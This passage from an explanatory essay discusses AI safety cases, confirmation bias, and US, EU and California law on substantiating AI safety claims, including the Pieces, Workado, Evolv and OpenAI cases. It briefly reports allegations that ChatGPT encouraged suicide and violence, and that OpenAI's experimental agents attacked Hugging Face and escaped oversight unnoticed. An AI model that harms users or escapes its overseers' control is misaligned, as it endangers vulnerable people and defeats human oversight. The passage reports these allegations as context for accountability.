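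Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is the problem. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe," she writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, "whether it is or not." Because of confirmation bias, people notice and interpret evidence in ways that favour their goal, so those trying to prove that a system is safe will find evidence that it is. If they can always find it, readers learn almost nothing from a favourable conclusion. Leveson proposes to stop certifying systems on the basis of such arguments.

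Leveson overstates the Nimrod investigation's finding when she says that it placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave, who led the investigation, lists the outsourced safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, a history of fuel leaks and cuts in funding. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, so on his view the RAF's mistake was to do this one badly.

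But even careful authors may find confirmation bias hard to avoid. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research which found that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, but they accept this one as credible.

### How to make a safety case harder to bend

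One reply is to have someone argue the opposite. The clinics' insurer could pay a team to write the strongest argument that the assistant causes more than ten serious cases a year. The team would probably start with the night shifts, the Spanish version and the man whose flag waited fifty minutes. If such teams usually find the fatal flaw in a bad safety case, a safety case they can't refute deserves more trust.

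A successful counter-case doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues say that their counter-cases don't try to show that severe harm will happen, only that DeepMind hasn't yet established its conclusion. They also set out to show that DeepMind's model wasn't safe to deploy, and people who look for faults with that aim will find some in almost any document.

Haddon-Cave wanted to build the same attitude into the safety case itself by renaming it a "risk case". Some writers on AI have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

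Another reply is to give the case to independent reviewers with the power to reject it. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a response to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Wilkinson says that British and Australian offshore oil regulators rigorously challenge every safety case for this reason. Wilkinson also finds no support for Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases. Wilkinson is a former regulator who helped develop the British system, and so isn't neutral, but agrees with Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work. Such studies are difficult because major disasters are rare and many other things affect them. The best evidence Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies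 identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before.

Outsiders can review a safety case without writing it. Haddon-Cave blamed consultants who had never seen the aircraft, and wanted the people who flew and maintained it to have a major role in writing the case. The triage company's nurses should likewise help write its case, since they know about the trick with the timer. Outsiders can then challenge it, and the DeepMind review suggests that even a short review can be useful, because the reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, could see many of the main problems when they first read the paper.

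Safety cases also need expiry conditions, as audits do. DeepMind expected the conclusion of its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this period to anything measurable. They also objected that the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities the case said were missing, because those abilities also make a model more useful. They recommend stating which changes to the model or its use would invalidate the case, and what evidence would overturn its conclusion.

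Besides changes to the model or the queue, the triage company could specify a result that would invalidate its safety case, such as nurses answering more than 2% of flags late in any month. Setting that limit in advance also reduces confirmation bias, because if 4% of flags are late in March, the company can't easily decide that 4% was acceptable all along.

### How far AI companies use safety cases

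By November 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Several leading developers mention safety cases in these frameworks, for example to justify their safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. But adoption was limited and inconsistent, and experts disagreed about whether the method suits general-purpose AI. One reason for doubt, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, is that engineers usually specify what a machine will do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, so they can't list every hazard in advance.

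Bengio and colleagues also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations' reports on how they manage AI risks. Few of the organisations disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched practice. Other studies found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Such a company could record a death from a heart attack without updating a safety case that described the nurses' queue as reliable.

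The situation was similar in 2026. Feakins and colleagues name Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers whose frameworks include safety cases, and say researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published several sketches and templates. Most of this work shows what a safety case for advanced AI might look like. DeepMind's safety case is one of the few written about a real model. The company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but Feakins and colleagues couldn't establish whether it played any part in the decision to release the model.

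## What the law requires a company to prove

American law requires a company to have evidence before it tells customers that its product is safe, though it doesn't generally require the company to write a safety case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Since a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer, it has held that an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce.

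### Evidence before the claim

The rule depends on what buyers take an advertisement to mean. When the triage company writes "It is safe", buyers assume the company has grounds for saying so. If it has none, it has misled them, even if the assistant turns out to be safe. Suppose the company publishes the claim in January, starts following up patients in February and finds only three serious cases by the following January. It could then fairly make the claim, but the original advertisement would still have broken the rule.

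A company that advertises a level of proof, as in "clinical tests show", must have at least that level. If an ad doesn't claim a level of proof, the FTC decides how much evidence is required by considering the type of product and claim, the harm a false claim could do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would think sufficient.

For health and safety claims, the FTC usually asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Its orders typically define this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The definition sets no sample size or confidence level. For claims that a product treats or prevents a disease, the FTC generally expects randomised trials. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the juice company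 POM Wonderful needed at least one such trial to support claims of this kind.

The evidence also has to match the claim. The triage company's test supports the statement that its system caught or flagged 97 of 100 written emergencies, but not the broader claim that it "catches 97% of emergencies".

A company needs no evidence for vague praise such as "the friendliest assistant in healthcare", which courts treat as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on. "Responsible AI" is a borderline case, and a company that wants to avoid legal trouble has a reason to prefer that phrase to a numerical claim.

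The FTC doesn't approve advertisements in advance or make companies publish their evidence, so a clinic manager who reads "It is safe" can't tell how much evidence the company has, if any. The manager can ask to see the evidence, though, and a company that followed the rule should have some to show.

### Testimonials and typical results

Under the FTC's endorsement guides, a company that advertises a customer's experience with an important feature of its product, as in a customer showcase, needs evidence that the result is typical, because readers will probably assume that other customers can generally expect the same. Without that evidence, the company should clearly state the result that customers can generally expect, and it needs evidence for that figure too. The testimonials themselves don't count as scientific evidence.

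Before 2009, a company could rely on a disclaimer such as "results not typical". The FTC tested such disclaimers and found that they didn't do enough to stop readers from treating testimonials as representative. That fits the later experiment in which people bet on unicorn founders after acknowledging that the examples were one-sided.

Suppose the thirty clinics on the triage company's page cut their waiting times by 40% on average, but the typical clinic among all 1,000 cut them by 8%. The company should print the 8% beside the clinics' stories. If it paid clinics to appear or gave them a discount, it should disclose that too.

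Safety is harder, because a page about waiting times may not make any safety claim. An omission can still be deceptive if it makes the rest of the page misleading, but whether buyers would take thirty satisfied clinics as a sign of safety is a question of fact, and the company would dispute it. If the page were headed "Proven safe", it would clearly make a safety claim about the company's deployments in general, and "proven" implies strong evidence. Thirty clinics that the company picked wouldn't be enough, because they may not represent the others. If the company also knew of serious harm at 200 other clinics, its legal position would be much worse than that of a company that had failed to check.

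The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law but aren't law themselves, so the agency would still have to show that the page was likely to mislead buyers about something that mattered to them.

### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had announced generating more than 5.4 million summaries.

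If the rate applies to summaries, it implies that fewer than 54 of them contained a severe error. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors to support the rate with 95% confidence. But a reader would first need to know what counted as a "severe" error, and whether the 100,000 referred to summaries, sentences or something else.

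The Texas attorney general called Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with the company in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024), but Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces said the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state could cancel it after one.

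Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by its hallucination rate. The settlement doesn't establish who was right, so hospitals still don't know how often the software made severe errors. The requirement to define the metrics may help hospitals more than a fine would have, since they can't check a figure without knowing what it measures.

### Two Federal Trade Commission cases

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned to classify academic writing, but Workado sold the tool for general use. In independent testing on general-purpose text, it was right 53% of the time.

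If the tool is equally accurate on AI-written and human-written text, it is 49 times as likely to flag an AI-written text as a human-written one at 98% accuracy, but only about 1.1 times as likely at 53%. A teacher who relied on the advertised 98% could have accused many honest students. Workado paid no fine, but it accepted an order, final in August 2025, that requires it to have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about accuracy and to notify customers of the settlement.

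The other case involved Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based scanners that check for weapons at the entrances to schools and other buildings. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In one school, according to the agency, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

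A detector can nearly always catch more dangers by raising more false alarms, so its detection rate and false alarm rate mean little unless reported together. The sepsis model in Michigan involved the same trade-off. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts and is barred from making unsupported claims about detection. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and said the case concerned its past marketing, not the value of its scanners.

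Neither company paid a fine, which is common for a first offence. A Supreme Court decision in 2021 also made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money. A company willing to take risks could therefore advertise an unsupported figure for years and, when caught, have to do little more than withdraw it. Breaking an FTC order is much more expensive, at over $50,000 per violation.

The FTC has since changed its approach to AI, but the substantiation rule is still in force, and the agency brought the Workado case under its new leadership. In July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving its users a means of deceiving others, not of making an unsupported claim about its own product.

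### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful.

The statements at issue, described in Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), include assurances to parents, the description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states say ChatGPT has in fact encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. They also allege OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives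 life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

A verified conversation in which ChatGPT coached a teenager towards suicide wouldn't show how often this happens, but the states may not need to prove that. If internal documents show that staff warned of a danger in March, and the company told parents in April that the product was safe, that sequence alone would be strong evidence of deception.

Florida, which sued in June, is challenging a similar statement. ChatGPT's page for parents said "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with the reply "Not so". Taken literally, the statement describes how OpenAI worked, and it could be true of a dangerous product. The state will presumably argue that parents read it as a promise that the product was safe.

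OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

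Neither figure measures harm. The average would be under 15 minutes even if 1% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five hours a day and the other 99% used it for 12 minutes, and that 1% might be the group to worry about. The safeguards OpenAI introduced in August with a version for teenagers are a better reply. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate that version, although the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the version's protections don't work as intended.

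Part of the dispute is about how much harm is acceptable. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. "We refuse to accept that," Bird said. Regulators weigh the benefits and harms of medicines in much the same way, but drug companies must list the harms on the label. The states complain that OpenAI told consumers something more reassuring.

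The eight states suing OpenAI have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, so the suits amount to little more than one independent judgment that OpenAI did wrong. Platformer notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and attorneys general in most states have to win elections, which gives them a reason to sue an unpopular company.

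OpenAI could face heavier consequences than the companies in the FTC cases. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 where the victim was older or disabled, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work.

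Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's suit in November is about the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If true, this is a clear example of a responsibility claim that records can refute. All these cases are at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

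### Duties that don't depend on an advertisement

Advertising law does not require evidence from a company that makes no claims. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have evidence before putting the system on the market, whatever the provider says in public. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, so the Act would probably cover the clinics' assistant.

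The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It must test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, which would stop the triage company from choosing its 95% pass mark after seeing early results. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and keep the technical file for ten years. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

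The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to decide what error rate is acceptable. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider also carries out the assessment itself. An outside body would be involved if the assistant were a type of medical device that already needs independent certification, as triage software often is.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

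California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The largest developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. When they release a new model, these developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

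The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception could matter a great deal in a case like the one over Hugging Face, where California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A company that promised constant oversight would have trouble claiming good faith if it ignored such signs, but it might succeed if it missed them. The caption of California's complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance.

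| | US advertising law | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company needs evidence | Before it makes an objective claim | Before it puts the system on the market | No set standard, but it must publish risk summaries at release |
| Effect of saying nothing | No duty to have evidence | The duty still applies | The largest developers must still publish |
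| Who checks | The FTC or a state, usually afterwards | Often the provider itself, with authorities able to inspect | California's attorney general |
| The heart attack death | Relevant if the company advertised safety | Relevant | Outside the law, which covers disasters with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. By the middle of 2026, ChatGPT was bringing in about $2 billion a month, according to News From The States, or about $1 million every twenty minutes. The reputational damage from a finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would probably cost the company more than the fine.

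### Whether liability produces better evidence

The best argument for liability is that it makes false claims expensive for the companies most likely to make them. Suppose that without penalties, 90% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones advertise a low rate of harm. The advertisement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so buyers should ignore it. If penalties reduced those shares to 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones, the ratio would rise to 4. Careful companies would benefit too, because buyers would have a reason to believe them.

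Penalties for unsupported claims would also encourage companies to measure their results. A company that spends a million dollars following up patients may now have to compete with one that made up a better figure. If the second company had to produce its evidence, it would have to pay for a study or drop the claim.

A company can also avoid liability by saying less. Pieces got into trouble over a precise number, while a rival that called its software "highly accurate" might have escaped attention. Lawyers who see this will advise their clients to avoid numbers, and buyers will get more pages about "trusted, responsible AI". Companies' warnings to investors about AI are often just as vague.

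Liability could even discourage companies from looking for harm, because a court may later order a company to hand over the records of any internal test that found a problem. The states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and a company that had never investigated would have had less to admit. OpenAI says it will continue to share details of such cases, Stan reports, but other companies may choose to investigate or disclose less.

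The objection that companies will stay silent is strong against advertising law alone, but weaker where the law also requires them to measure and disclose certain things. The triage company can't respond to the threat of a lawsuit by leaving its accuracy out of instructions that the EU requires. But disclosure duties have to be specific. New York City let employers decide whether its audit law applied to them, and most published nothing.

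The fear of investigating needs a different remedy. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, so the triage company could start sorting its queue by urgency the day after the man's death without giving his family's lawyers an admission of fault. Since 2005, federal law has also kept most of the material in error reports that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations from being used as evidence in court. This makes staff more willing to report mistakes, but it can keep the same reports from injured patients. A legislature could protect nurses' candid accounts of what went wrong while still requiring the company to publish how many patients were seriously harmed.
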